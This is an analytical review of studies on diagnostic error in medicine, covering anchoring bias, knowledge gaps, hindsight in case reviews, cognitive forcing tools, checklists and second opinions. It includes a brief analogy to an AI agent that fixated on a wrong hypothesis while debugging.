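Al Essa and colleagues designed their experiment on distracting details to test these two explanations. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases each. Four cases had no distracting detail, four had one at the beginning, and four had one at the end. The researchers divided reading time by the number of words, because the versions differed in length:

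| Position of the distracting detail | Average accuracy score | Average score for mistakes that matched the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Students spent less time reading when the detail came early, which fits premature closure and counts against competition between hypotheses. When the detail came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly from cases without it. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could also make students faster, if they read on only to find support for the diagnosis they already had in mind.

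Skimming explains the mistakes less well. The detail led to almost as many matching mistakes when it came at the end of a case as when it came at the beginning. Little was left to skim by the end, so reading less can't be the only way the detail caused errors. Al Essa and colleagues also compared only the averages for each condition. Their evidence would be stronger if they had shown that students made their mistakes on the cases they rushed through.

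The position of the detail may not matter much, since accuracy scores for early and late details did not differ significantly. However, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) found in *Why do doctors make mistakes?* that distracting details did no harm near the end of a case. Inexperienced students may be easier to mislead at any point. Their average score was only 0.27 without any distraction, so many probably lacked the knowledge to make the right diagnosis.

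### Anchoring in real emergency departments

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in ordinary practice. They studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Shortness of breath can also be a symptom of pulmonary embolism. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

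The patients' records already listed heart failure, so its mention in the note should have told the physician little. Yet physicians handled these visits differently, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and compared visits to the same physician:

| Adjusted result | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
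| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Tested for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested about a third fewer patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure, although these patients turned out to have one about as often as the others. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note probably delayed the diagnosis.

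The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for delayed diagnosis. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure, and physicians found an embolism during 0.05% of them (unadjusted), or about two visits. At the rate for the other visits, they would have found about eleven, so the whole difference is about nine cases.

Some of the reduction in testing may also have been reasonable. The patients for whom nurses mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer known risk factors for a clot, and the nurse or the patient may have had reasons for suspecting heart failure that were not recorded in the database. Given the margin of error on the 30-day figures, the embolism risk could have been about a fifth lower in this group. Physicians test when the risk seems high enough, so even a modest difference could put many patients below that threshold.

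The physicians may also have been responding to how patients described their symptoms rather than to the note. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. For example, researchers could hide the nurse's suggested diagnosis from randomly chosen physicians until they had listed possible causes themselves.

### Bias or missing knowledge

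Pat Croskerry, a leading writer on diagnostic error, attributes many mistakes to cognitive biases that physicians can learn to recognise. He draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Intuition usually works but is prone to bias, which analysis can correct. According to Hartigan and colleagues, a physician correcting for bias has to know the common biases, notice when one is affecting their judgement, decide to intervene and apply a strategy against it.

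The view that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge is still common in medical teaching. Ginsburg (2025) teaches it in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents (physicians in specialist training).

Geoffrey Norman and his collaborators dispute this. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic expertise. Norman has also argued that a lack of knowledge can look like premature closure. A physician who knows of fewer diseases that fit the symptoms has fewer alternatives to consider, which a reviewer can mistake for stopping the search too early. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) rejects Norman's claim that gaps in knowledge are the main cause of diagnostic errors. Both causes can operate in the same case, so the dispute is largely about which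 one matters more.

Meyer's simulator trial offers some support for each side. Among the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who got the case right knew no more than those who got it wrong. Students who had listed the typical features of heart attack pain in a questionnaire were no more likely to ask the patient about them than those who had not. Ignorance does not easily explain why students failed to use knowledge they had. But the questionnaire only tested whether they could list symptoms, and they may not have known which ones distinguish a heart attack from an embolism.

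The wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points among physicians and 65 among students. This fits the idea that knowledge protects against bias, though physicians may simply be more willing to contradict a colleague.

Other experiments directly measured knowledge of the findings that distinguish similar diseases. They tested for availability bias, the tendency to judge a diagnosis more likely because an example comes easily to mind. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 residents diagnosed four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen but had other causes. Residents who knew more of the distinguishing findings gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. But the residents who knew more may also have differed in other ways, such as being more careful.

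Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, dealt with that problem by assigning the knowledge at random. They trained 91 residents on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, then compared their lists with those of experts. A week later, each resident read a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, which made that diagnosis easy to recall. They then diagnosed six new cases, three that resembled hepatitis and three that resembled inflammatory bowel disease, though none was either. Sorting the accuracy scores by which diseases the residents had trained on gives:

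| Training | No similar case beforehand | Similar case beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| On these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| On the other group of diseases | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Seeing a similar case beforehand seems to have misled residents who had not trained on the diseases in question. Their gap of 0.16 (right-hand column) was statistically significant, so the bias was probably real. The earlier case made almost no difference to residents who had trained on the diseases, and their gap of 0.05 (left-hand column) was not significant. Both groups had practised the same method of weighing findings, so a general habit of careful reasoning can't explain why only one group resisted the bias.

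This is good evidence that specific knowledge can protect against bias, at least in written cases and a week after training. But the study didn't measure how many hospital errors come from missing knowledge. The bias it tested also came from a recent case, and a physician may find it harder to give up a diagnosis after acting on it for several days.

### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Much of the evidence for bias as a leading cause of diagnostic error comes from reviews of cases that had already gone wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested how reliable such reviews are (*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, 2017). They asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and choose from a list which biases were present. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

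The reviewers reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 would be perfect.

The reviewers probably didn't disagree because they lacked interest in the subject, since Zwaan and colleagues recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The society's *Clinical Reasoning Toolkit* includes a two-page summary of 21 heuristics and biases. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so reviewers might agree more often on clearer ones. But ambiguity doesn't explain why they reported nearly twice as many biases when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

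Physicians who review their own cases also find biases easily. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes 24 residents who each presented a case and had a list of biases and errors to consult. They identified an average of 3.7 per case, most often anchoring. Eleven of the 24 also said that a gap in knowledge had contributed. Counting only the biases or only the knowledge gaps could therefore give a misleading explanation of what went wrong.

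Hindsight makes the evidence for bias less reliable, but it doesn't support missing knowledge as the explanation instead, because a reviewer who knows the right diagnosis may also overestimate how obvious it should have been to a well-informed physician. Marx and colleagues tried to limit hindsight by reading each record in chronological order, but they still had the whole record in front of them.

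### What each account predicts about remedies

If biases cause most diagnostic errors and physicians can learn to notice them, teaching about biases should reduce errors in diagnosing many diseases, including ones the training never mentioned. A rule to stop and reconsider should also help, because it gives physicians a chance to correct their first impression through slow thinking.

If missing knowledge causes most errors, a general warning should prevent few of them. A physician who does not know that blood-filled blisters can indicate necrotising fasciitis will not learn it by pausing. Teaching that fact should help, but only with that disease and others that resemble it. Reflection should mainly help physicians who know enough to recognise the right diagnosis when they look again.

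Some remedies would work on either account. A list of possible diagnoses prompts physicians to consider alternatives they had neglected, but it also supplies ones they did not know. A reduction in errors would therefore not be enough to show which account is right. A more informative trial would first test physicians' knowledge of the diseases, then compare the list with a general instruction to consider alternatives.

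### When an agent's log looks like fixation

One of Braun's students had a patient with tuberculosis. The student opened the laboratory report, which described acid-resistant rods, a typical sign of the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, but diagnosed only "infection". The student later wrote, "Unfortunately, I can't remember which pathogen this kind of staining indicates." Without that explanation, the screen records would suggest that the student had seen the decisive evidence and ignored it.

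An agent's log can be misleading in the same way. In the Valkey case, the agent kept blaming a memory shortage after a network check had reached the database and the application's connection had failed. It may have been committed to its hypothesis, or it may not have known what those two results meant together. One could test this by showing a fresh copy of the model only the two results and asking what they imply. If the copy can't explain them, the agent probably needs better information about the system more than a reminder to keep an open mind.

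If the copy can say what the two results imply, the original agent may still have failed to use what it knew, like the students who could list the features of heart attack pain but did not ask about them. One could then resume the original run and tell the agent what the results imply. If it changes its diagnosis, it had missed the connection. If it accepts the point but still blames memory without giving a good reason, commitment becomes a much more likely explanation.

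## Trials of cognitive forcing, reflection and checklists in medicine

To keep physicians from settling on a wrong diagnosis, medical teachers have had them stop at set points, question their reasoning or work through a checklist. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on students and trainees diagnosing written or simulated cases. The average gain is small, and larger gains came mainly from remedies that involved considering something specific or returning to the patient's data.

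### Fixed rules and planned pauses

Croskerry proposed cognitive forcing strategies in 2003. Each one ties a fixed rule to a situation in which clinicians tend to make a particular mistake, so that they take an extra step there even when they feel sure. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught students a version modelled on Croskerry's, in which a clinician:

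1. learns what the common biases are and where they cause errors;
2. monitors their own reasoning while making a decision;
3. identifies a bias that might be at work;
4. takes a deliberate step to counter it.

One target of cognitive forcing is search satisficing, the tendency to stop looking after finding one diagnosis. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, give the example of a physician who finds a serious head injury and misses a neck injury. A forcing rule for this would be to check the neck after any serious head injury before ending the examination. Suppose a patient has fallen from a ladder and a scan shows a fractured skull. The fracture explains the patient's condition, so the physician has no particular reason to keep looking. The rule still applies, because it depends on the head injury and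 not on the physician having doubts. This is its main attraction as a remedy for commitment, since a physician committed to a diagnosis may feel no doubt.

A diagnostic time-out is a more general method, in which the clinician pauses at a planned moment to review the working diagnosis. In Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues' *Diagnostic Reboot* (2021), residents were to do this for any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. That trigger misses patients whose physicians are confident but wrong.

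### Teaching and prompting people to think again

Sherbino and colleagues gave 145 final-year students a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, while 46 others had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed six test cases, each with an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG). Two cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated finger joint alongside a broken bone in the hand. Two had only one diagnosis, to catch students who searched too much. In the last two, an uncommon disease looked like a common one.

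| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The training may have failed because a rule to search again does not teach students to tell a real finding from an imagined one. The second row shows that both groups reported a second diagnosis at least as often when none existed as when one did, so many students were evidently willing to keep looking but could not make that distinction.

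The trial did not assign students to groups at random. Students in the first eight rotations got the training, and those in the next three did not. The trial could also reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that forcing strategies may suit experts better than students, because experts rely more on the fast, intuitive thinking that the strategies are meant to correct.

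*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a set of questions for people to answer while they work, with the mnemonic SLOW: whether you are *sure* and why, what is *lacking* in the data, what would follow if the *opposite* were true, and what the *worst* case is. Volunteers ranging from students to senior physicians solved ten online cases designed to trigger biases, and a randomly chosen half had to answer the SLOW questions after each case. The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group got 3.1.

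About three quarters of the 300 people who started gave too few usable answers, which left 37 in each group. O'Sullivan and Schofield say the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. But the margin of error runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so even the best result in that range is a gain of less than half a case in ten.

The participants may have barely used the tool. The SLOW group spent 1,472 seconds on the ten cases and the control group spent 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case. That is very little time to answer four probing questions, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through them.

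In a separate set of interviews, 20 doctors and students solved the cases aloud, most of them using SLOW. They rarely changed an answer, though they did so slightly more often with SLOW. They liked the tool, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it made the participants' treatment plans safer. Thinking aloud also slows people down, so participants may have used SLOW more thoughtfully in the interviews than in the trial.

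Chew and colleagues tested a similar mnemonic, TWED. It prompts physicians to consider *threats* to life or limb, what else the problem could be if they are *wrong*, the *evidence* for and against the diagnosis, and *dispositional* factors such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. After a two-hour tutorial and two weeks of practice, 48 final-year students took a test alongside 40 who had not learned TWED. The test measured how they responded to new information. In one question, a man had chest pain and breathlessness after a blow to the chest, and students judged how useful an ECG would be if he were also tender on the lower right side. They scored points for agreeing with a panel of ten emergency physicians.

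The median score was 18.65 out of 30 with TWED and 18.15 without, which is not a significant difference. The TWED group was ahead in the first half of the test, 9.15 to 8.18, but slightly behind in the second. Chew and colleagues suspect that the students spent too long on the early cases and then had to rush, and some students reported this. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the halves separately also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

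An earlier study by Chew's group was more encouraging. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* reports that students who had learned about biases did significantly better than others on five cases with common biases built into them. The cases were designed around the lesson, so this is weaker evidence than success on cases that resemble a normal working day.

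### Structured reflection

Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed a more demanding procedure. The physician gives a first diagnosis and lists the alternatives. For each diagnosis, they write down the findings that support it, those that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. They then rank the diagnoses and choose one. For a patient with chest pain and breathlessness, a physician considering pulmonary embolism might list both symptoms as supporting it, pain spreading to the left arm as counting against it, and pain on breathing in as expected but missing.

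The lists make it harder to count only the evidence that fits, and the entries for missing findings draw attention to things nobody has mentioned. But the procedure works only if the physician knows which findings to expect.

Reflection on initial diagnoses has improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice, particularly in complex cases, according to Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. But in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version of the procedure made students more accurate than a first impression did. The cases were difficult and accuracy was low, so the students had plenty of room to improve. One explanation offered in the study is that students reason analytically from the start,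 so their "first impression" may already have been the product of reflection.

Reflection can also fail among more experienced clinicians. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment on dengue fever in which availability bias led residents to make errors, and reflection did not always correct them.

Deliberate reflection also does not easily become a habit. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied worked examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases without a reminder to use it. Compared with residents who had only practised diagnosing, they were no more accurate, took no longer, and mentioned no more evidence against their diagnoses. Reflection may help when someone requires it for the case at hand, but teaching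 it may do little for later cases, much like Sherbino's seminar.

*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) reports the most impressive figures. Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and six residents each diagnosed ten cases. They gave a first diagnosis from the main complaint and some background, then received the remaining data and analysed their hypotheses. For half the cases, they listed the findings for and against each hypothesis and those that were missing, as Mamede does. For the other half, they drew a diagram of the possible causes and worked through it. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31% to 66% and the residents' from 40% to 70%. Of the changes that affected accuracy, 96% were from wrong to right.

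These gains may not come from reflection, because the participants got new information between their two answers. Seeing the rest of the patient's results should make anyone more accurate, and Bass and colleagues had no group that saw the same results without instructions. The specialists also skipped the diagram in 70% of the cases that called for it and did about as well by either method, which would make sense if most of the gain came from the new data. The study does show that these experienced physicians were willing to drop a first diagnosis when the evidence changed.

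### Lists of questions and lists of diagnoses

SLOW and TWED are debiasing checklists, which can apply to any patient, while a content checklist is specific to a symptom or a test. A 2020 brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares the two kinds and finds content checklists more promising, though on limited evidence. It describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a list of possible diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy on difficult cases and a debiasing checklist did not. On easy cases, students did worse with a checklist than when they relied on intuition.

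A list of diagnoses could help because it makes people consider alternatives or because it contains the answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, designed a study to distinguish these explanations. They had 90 fourth-year students diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests for each. One group just gave a diagnosis. A second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one for three of their six patients. The researchers warned this group that the list might not include the correct diagnosis.

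| Condition | Right diagnosis among those written down | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence (10–100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or list | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt, and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt, and a list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The bare prompt made no significant difference. Students who got it did consider alternatives, writing down nearly four diagnoses per case. But the right diagnosis was missing from their list in 31% of cases, and in at least another 16% they listed it and then chose a different one. The prompt left two separate problems unsolved, thinking of the right diagnosis and recognising it.

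A list with the right diagnosis clearly helped. A list without it may have done slight harm, though the fall from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. Taking the averages at face value, one can work out how often a list must include the right diagnosis, a proportion q, to do as well as no list at all:

0.75 × q + 0.43 × (1 − q) = 0.49, so q ≈ 0.19

A list would therefore do more good than harm overall even if it covered only one patient in five, and a list of 17 causes of breathlessness should cover far more than that. But the patients it leaves out will tend to have rare diseases, which physicians are already unlikely to think of. The students with an incomplete list were also about 9 points more confident than those with no list, but no more accurate.

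In a smaller trial, lists had no significant effect. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave ten written cases to two groups of 18 trainee surgeons of the face and jaw, and only one group received a list of diagnoses for each case. In a separate comparison, they gave trainees either 15 or 30 minutes for ten cases. Those with more time spent about 16 seconds more per case and made no fewer errors. The clearest difference was that first-year trainees made more mistakes than fourth-year trainees. This fits the view that knowledge matters more than pace, although groups of 18 are too small to rule out a useful effect of lists or extra time.

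### Going back to the evidence

Some content checklists list the parts of the evidence to inspect and name no diagnoses. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) tested one on 16 cardiology residents. Each resident interpreted 12 difficult ECGs and then checked each interpretation. They were told simply to check half of the interpretations silently, and to check the other half by going through the heart's rate, rhythm and axis, and then signs of thickened muscle, poor blood supply and abnormal intervals.

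The residents made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG. They removed 0.27 of these with the checklist and 0.04 with the plain instruction, or about 18% and 3% of their errors. Checking took 32 seconds with the checklist and 21 with the plain instruction. Eye tracking showed that residents using the checklist looked at more of the recording and made more of the small eye movements associated with close inspection. The extra time could account for some of the benefit, but the eye movements suggest that the checklist also changed how residents inspected the ECG.

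In an earlier study by the same group, clinicians diagnosed heart conditions on a simulator and then reviewed their diagnoses with a checklist. They found and fixed up to 10% of their errors when they could examine the simulator again, but the same checklist did not help when they worked from memory. A clinician's memory of an examination has the same mistakes and omissions as the examination itself, so reconsidering an early diagnosis from memory does not recover sounds they missed.

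A later experiment described by AHRQ did not reproduce the ECG result. Sibbald and others compared the ECG checklist with a debiasing checklist and with no checklist, and neither checklist improved performance overall.

AHRQ also offers an explanation for why diagnostic checklists have done less well than surgical ones. A surgical checklist prevents errors of execution. The surgeon knows that someone must confirm the patient's identity but may forget, so a reminder is enough. Many diagnostic errors are errors of planning, in which the clinician did what they intended but had the wrong idea. When prompted with "What else can it be?", they must check their own reasoning without any hint of what they missed. The ECG checklist is more like a surgical checklist, since cardiology residents know how to judge a heart rhythm and may only have skipped that step.

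### How large the average effect is

Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. Results varied widely, partly because three studies let participants train with the tool first. Without those three, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

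The margin of error in the SLOW trial implies that participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases out of ten. An improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would therefore be 0.3 cases out of ten, or three more correct diagnoses in every hundred.

An effect this small is hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it in a simple trial with two equal groups, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.20² = 392 people

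Khan's groups had 18 and the SLOW trial's had 37. Both would probably have found nothing significant even if their tools worked as well as the average one, and the margin of error in the SLOW trial does include a gain of 0.3 cases. So the null results rule out large benefits from general prompts better than they rule out small ones. (Trials in which each person tries both conditions, like Sibbald's, can manage with fewer people.)

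The same caution applies to the idea that specific content works better than general advice. Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups and identified no factor associated with larger improvements. The evidence for specific content comes from experiments that compared the two directly, chiefly those by Kämmer, Shimizu and Sibbald (2015). These experiments are more informative than comparisons across studies with different cases and participants, but they are few and small, and in Kämmer's the list that helped included the correct diagnosis.

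Reviewers have also disagreed about the general methods. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently improved reasoning. The review came out before the trials of SLOW and TWED.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

A clinician who reconsiders a diagnosis can correct an error or abandon a right answer. If they start out right in a share *a* of cases, correct a share *f* of their wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of their right ones, their accuracy changes by

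(1 − a) × f − a × s

Suppose reconsidering corrects 15% of a clinician's wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. On hard cases, where the clinician starts at 40% accuracy, accuracy rises by 9 − 2 = 7 points. On easy cases, where the clinician starts at 90%, it falls by 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 points, because there are many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. This may partly explain why checklists helped with Shimizu's hard cases and did harm with the easy ones.

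Ordinary hospital cases are closer to the easy end. In the Swiss study by Marx and colleagues, physicians missed a chance to make the right diagnosis in 15% of patients. If the other 85% had the right diagnosis, a rule to reconsider every diagnosis would have to correct wrong ones at nearly six times the rate at which it made right ones wrong, just to keep the number of right diagnoses the same.

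AHRQ points out that clinicians often can't tell which cases are difficult, which makes it hard to save reconsideration for those cases. Their confidence is not much of a guide. Students in Kämmer's study who had no list were on average only about 11 points more confident when right than when wrong, on a scale from 10 to 100. A trigger for reconsideration that doesn't depend on confidence, such as a known combination of injuries or a patient's failure to respond to treatment, avoids this problem.

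Reconsidering a diagnosis also takes time and can lead to extra tests, some of which carry risks. Kämmer and colleagues found no increase in testing, but their students already ordered about 24 of the 30 available tests without any prompt, and the tests harmed no one. Their result therefore can't be used to predict how many more scans a hospital should expect.

### From written cases to real patients

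AHRQ gives several reasons to think these experiments overstate the benefit. The cases are often harder than those clinicians normally see, and the participants are often students and residents, who have more room to improve. Participants also have to use the checklist every time, which busy clinicians may not do.

Written cases could also understate the benefit, because they usually supply all the information, so a second look can only change how someone interprets it. On a ward, a physician who reconsiders can ask the patient a new question. But the physician may also have defended the diagnosis to colleagues and treated the patient for it over several days. An experiment with a new case every few minutes can't reproduce that commitment, so it is uncertain whether a tool that helps students reconsider a first impression would also help physicians reconsider a diagnosis they have treated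 for a week.

Research on real patients is scarcer and mostly concerns other remedies. Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, found 26 studies of audit and communication measures in clinical settings, nine of them randomised trials. Most tested technology, such as computer alerts for abnormal results that nobody had followed up. These alerts catch forgotten tasks without requiring the physician to doubt a diagnosis.

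Walayat and colleagues tried their time-out tool on a hospital ward. Residents treated 25 eligible patients as usual over three months, then had the tool available for another three months and used it for seven patients. Six of the seven received a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 25 earlier patients, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for age and sex. The new diagnoses were not necessarily better, and some were refinements, such as from pneumonia to aspiration pneumonia, which is caused by inhaled food or fluid. Each use took about 20 minutes, and many residents said they had thought of using the tool but had no time.

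Hautz, Marcin and colleagues tested specific content in a much larger trial, with 1,204 patients, reported in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (2025). Emergency departments alternated between periods with and without a program that suggests diagnoses for the patient at hand. The German news site heise online reported the result under the headline "AI does not prevent misdiagnoses". This is a reason not to assume that Kämmer's 75% would hold in a hospital. Emergency physicians know far more than fourth-year students, so a list will less often tell them something new, and they can ignore it.

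Recommendations to hospitals therefore differ. AHRQ concluded in 2020 that diagnostic checklists were not ready for use in clinical practice. Two years later, Staal and colleagues called the average gain small but clinically important and said that hospitals could use reasoning tools routinely. For tools that take 20 minutes or apply to every patient, the evidence from real wards supports AHRQ's caution. The case for routine use is stronger for tools like the ECG checklist, which added 11 seconds to a check and had the reader look again at a recording that was still on the screen.

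## Second opinions in medicine and the value of independence

A physician who reconsiders a diagnosis has the same knowledge as before and often only a memory of the patient to work from. A second physician may know about diseases the first does not, and has no earlier diagnosis to defend. How much a second opinion helps depends on its quality and its independence from the first.

### How often the diagnosis changes

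*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the records of 120 patients who brought a new cancer diagnosis or a suspicious test result to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017) followed 485 patients in São Paulo whose surgeons had recommended a spinal operation. *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) studied a US programme that offered employees free second opinions. Physicians in that programme confirmed 56.8% of diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 14.8%, according to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies.

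| Patients | Diagnosis changed | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at a cancer centre | 13 patients (11%) | A new diagnosis that led to better expected treatment |
| 6,791 in a national programme | 14.8% | A different diagnosis, apart from clarifications |
| 485 advised to have spinal surgery | 47% | Any mismatch between diagnostic categories |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. At the cancer centre, a revised tumour stage did not count as a change if the treatment stayed the same. In the spinal study, 26 patients' diagnoses counted as changed because the second physicians placed the same kind of nerve problem at a different level of the spine. The mix of patients also affects the rates. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) found that only 5.1% of the 588 cancer patients in the national programme received a changed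 diagnosis.

The abstract of the spinal study reports a higher figure, with different diagnoses for 290 patients, or 59.8%. But 290 is also the number of patients the second physicians referred to a review board, so the abstract probably gives the wrong number. In the detailed breakdown, 257 diagnoses matched, so 47% did not.

### Why a change may not be an improvement

Two equally good physicians will often disagree. Suppose each is right about 80% of patients and their errors are independent. One will be right and the other wrong for

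2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of patients. In half of these cases the second opinion corrects an error, and in the other half it introduces one. Patients who always adopted the second diagnosis would be no better off on average, although nearly a third of them would have a changed diagnosis.

To find out whether second opinions are more accurate, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on either physician, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease, but they seldom have one. None of the studies Greenfield and colleagues reviewed had a control group or looked for unintended consequences. In the study by Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues, the cancer centre's own physicians judged whether its advice was better than the outside advice. They estimated how a typical patient would do, and did not check what happened to the actual patients. They thought 42 of the 120 patients had gained from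 a change in treatment and two had been harmed, one of them because the tumour bled while the patient was getting the second opinion. The reviewers worked in pairs and agreed almost perfectly about which changes mattered, but colleagues at one hospital may share the same preferences. Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues say they did not aim to establish firm rates.

A breast imaging study that Jahanzeb describes comes closer to measuring accuracy. It covered 147 patients without a cancer diagnosis who asked for a second reading of their images. The two readings differed for 47% of the suspicious areas, and the first reading had missed 35% of the cancers diagnosed after the second. Physicians normally confirm breast cancer with a biopsy, so these were probably real misses. To judge the overall benefit, one would also need to know how many healthy patients had a biopsy because of the second reading.

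The patients in these studies are also unusual because most of them chose to seek a second opinion. In *Seeking a second medical opinion*, an Israeli telephone survey, 38% of those who had sought one gave doubts about the diagnosis or treatment as a reason. Patients may doubt a diagnosis because it doesn't fit their symptoms, in which case it is more likely than average to be wrong. They may also be hoping for better news. At one neurology clinic in Greenfield's review, 59% of those seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment.

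Other patients seek second opinions for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. In the US programme, 41.3% mainly wanted help choosing a treatment and 34.8% had concerns about the diagnosis, according to Becker's Spine Review (*Second opinions often result in diagnosis or treatment changes*). The diagnosis changed for 14.8% of patients overall. If all of them had been in the group with diagnostic concerns, the rate would have been 43% in that group (14.8 / 34.8) and zero among everyone else. The real split is probably less extreme, but the 14.8% average may describe neither group well.

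The rate also depends on who requests the second opinion. In a study of 684 men with prostate cancer, also in Jahanzeb's review, the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when the urologist had requested it and in 25.0% when the patient had. Urologists may have been better at picking out doubtful cases. Neither figure can be used to estimate how many diagnoses would change if every patient got a second opinion.

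### When the second physician knows the first opinion

The second physicians in the spinal study did not know the first diagnosis. In ordinary practice, they often learn it from the patient or the referral. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues, in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?* (2012), tested whether this knowledge changes their advice. They gave questionnaires to 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel, with eight imaginary patients for each specialty. The physicians chose between treatments that ranged from conservative to more interventional, such as surgery. Only one of the two groups in each specialty read what another physician had advised.

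Surgeons were more likely to choose an interventional treatment when the other physician had suggested one, with odds 1.44 times as high (margin of error 1.12 to 1.85). For a surgeon otherwise equally likely to choose either treatment, this would raise the probability of choosing the more interventional one from 50% to about 59%. The effect was statistically significant in four of the eight cases, and experienced surgeons responded much like less experienced ones.

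The neurologists showed no clear effect, with an odds ratio of 1.09 and a margin of error from 0.81 to 1.46. That range overlaps with the surgeons' range, so the study is not good evidence that surgeons are easier to influence than neurologists.

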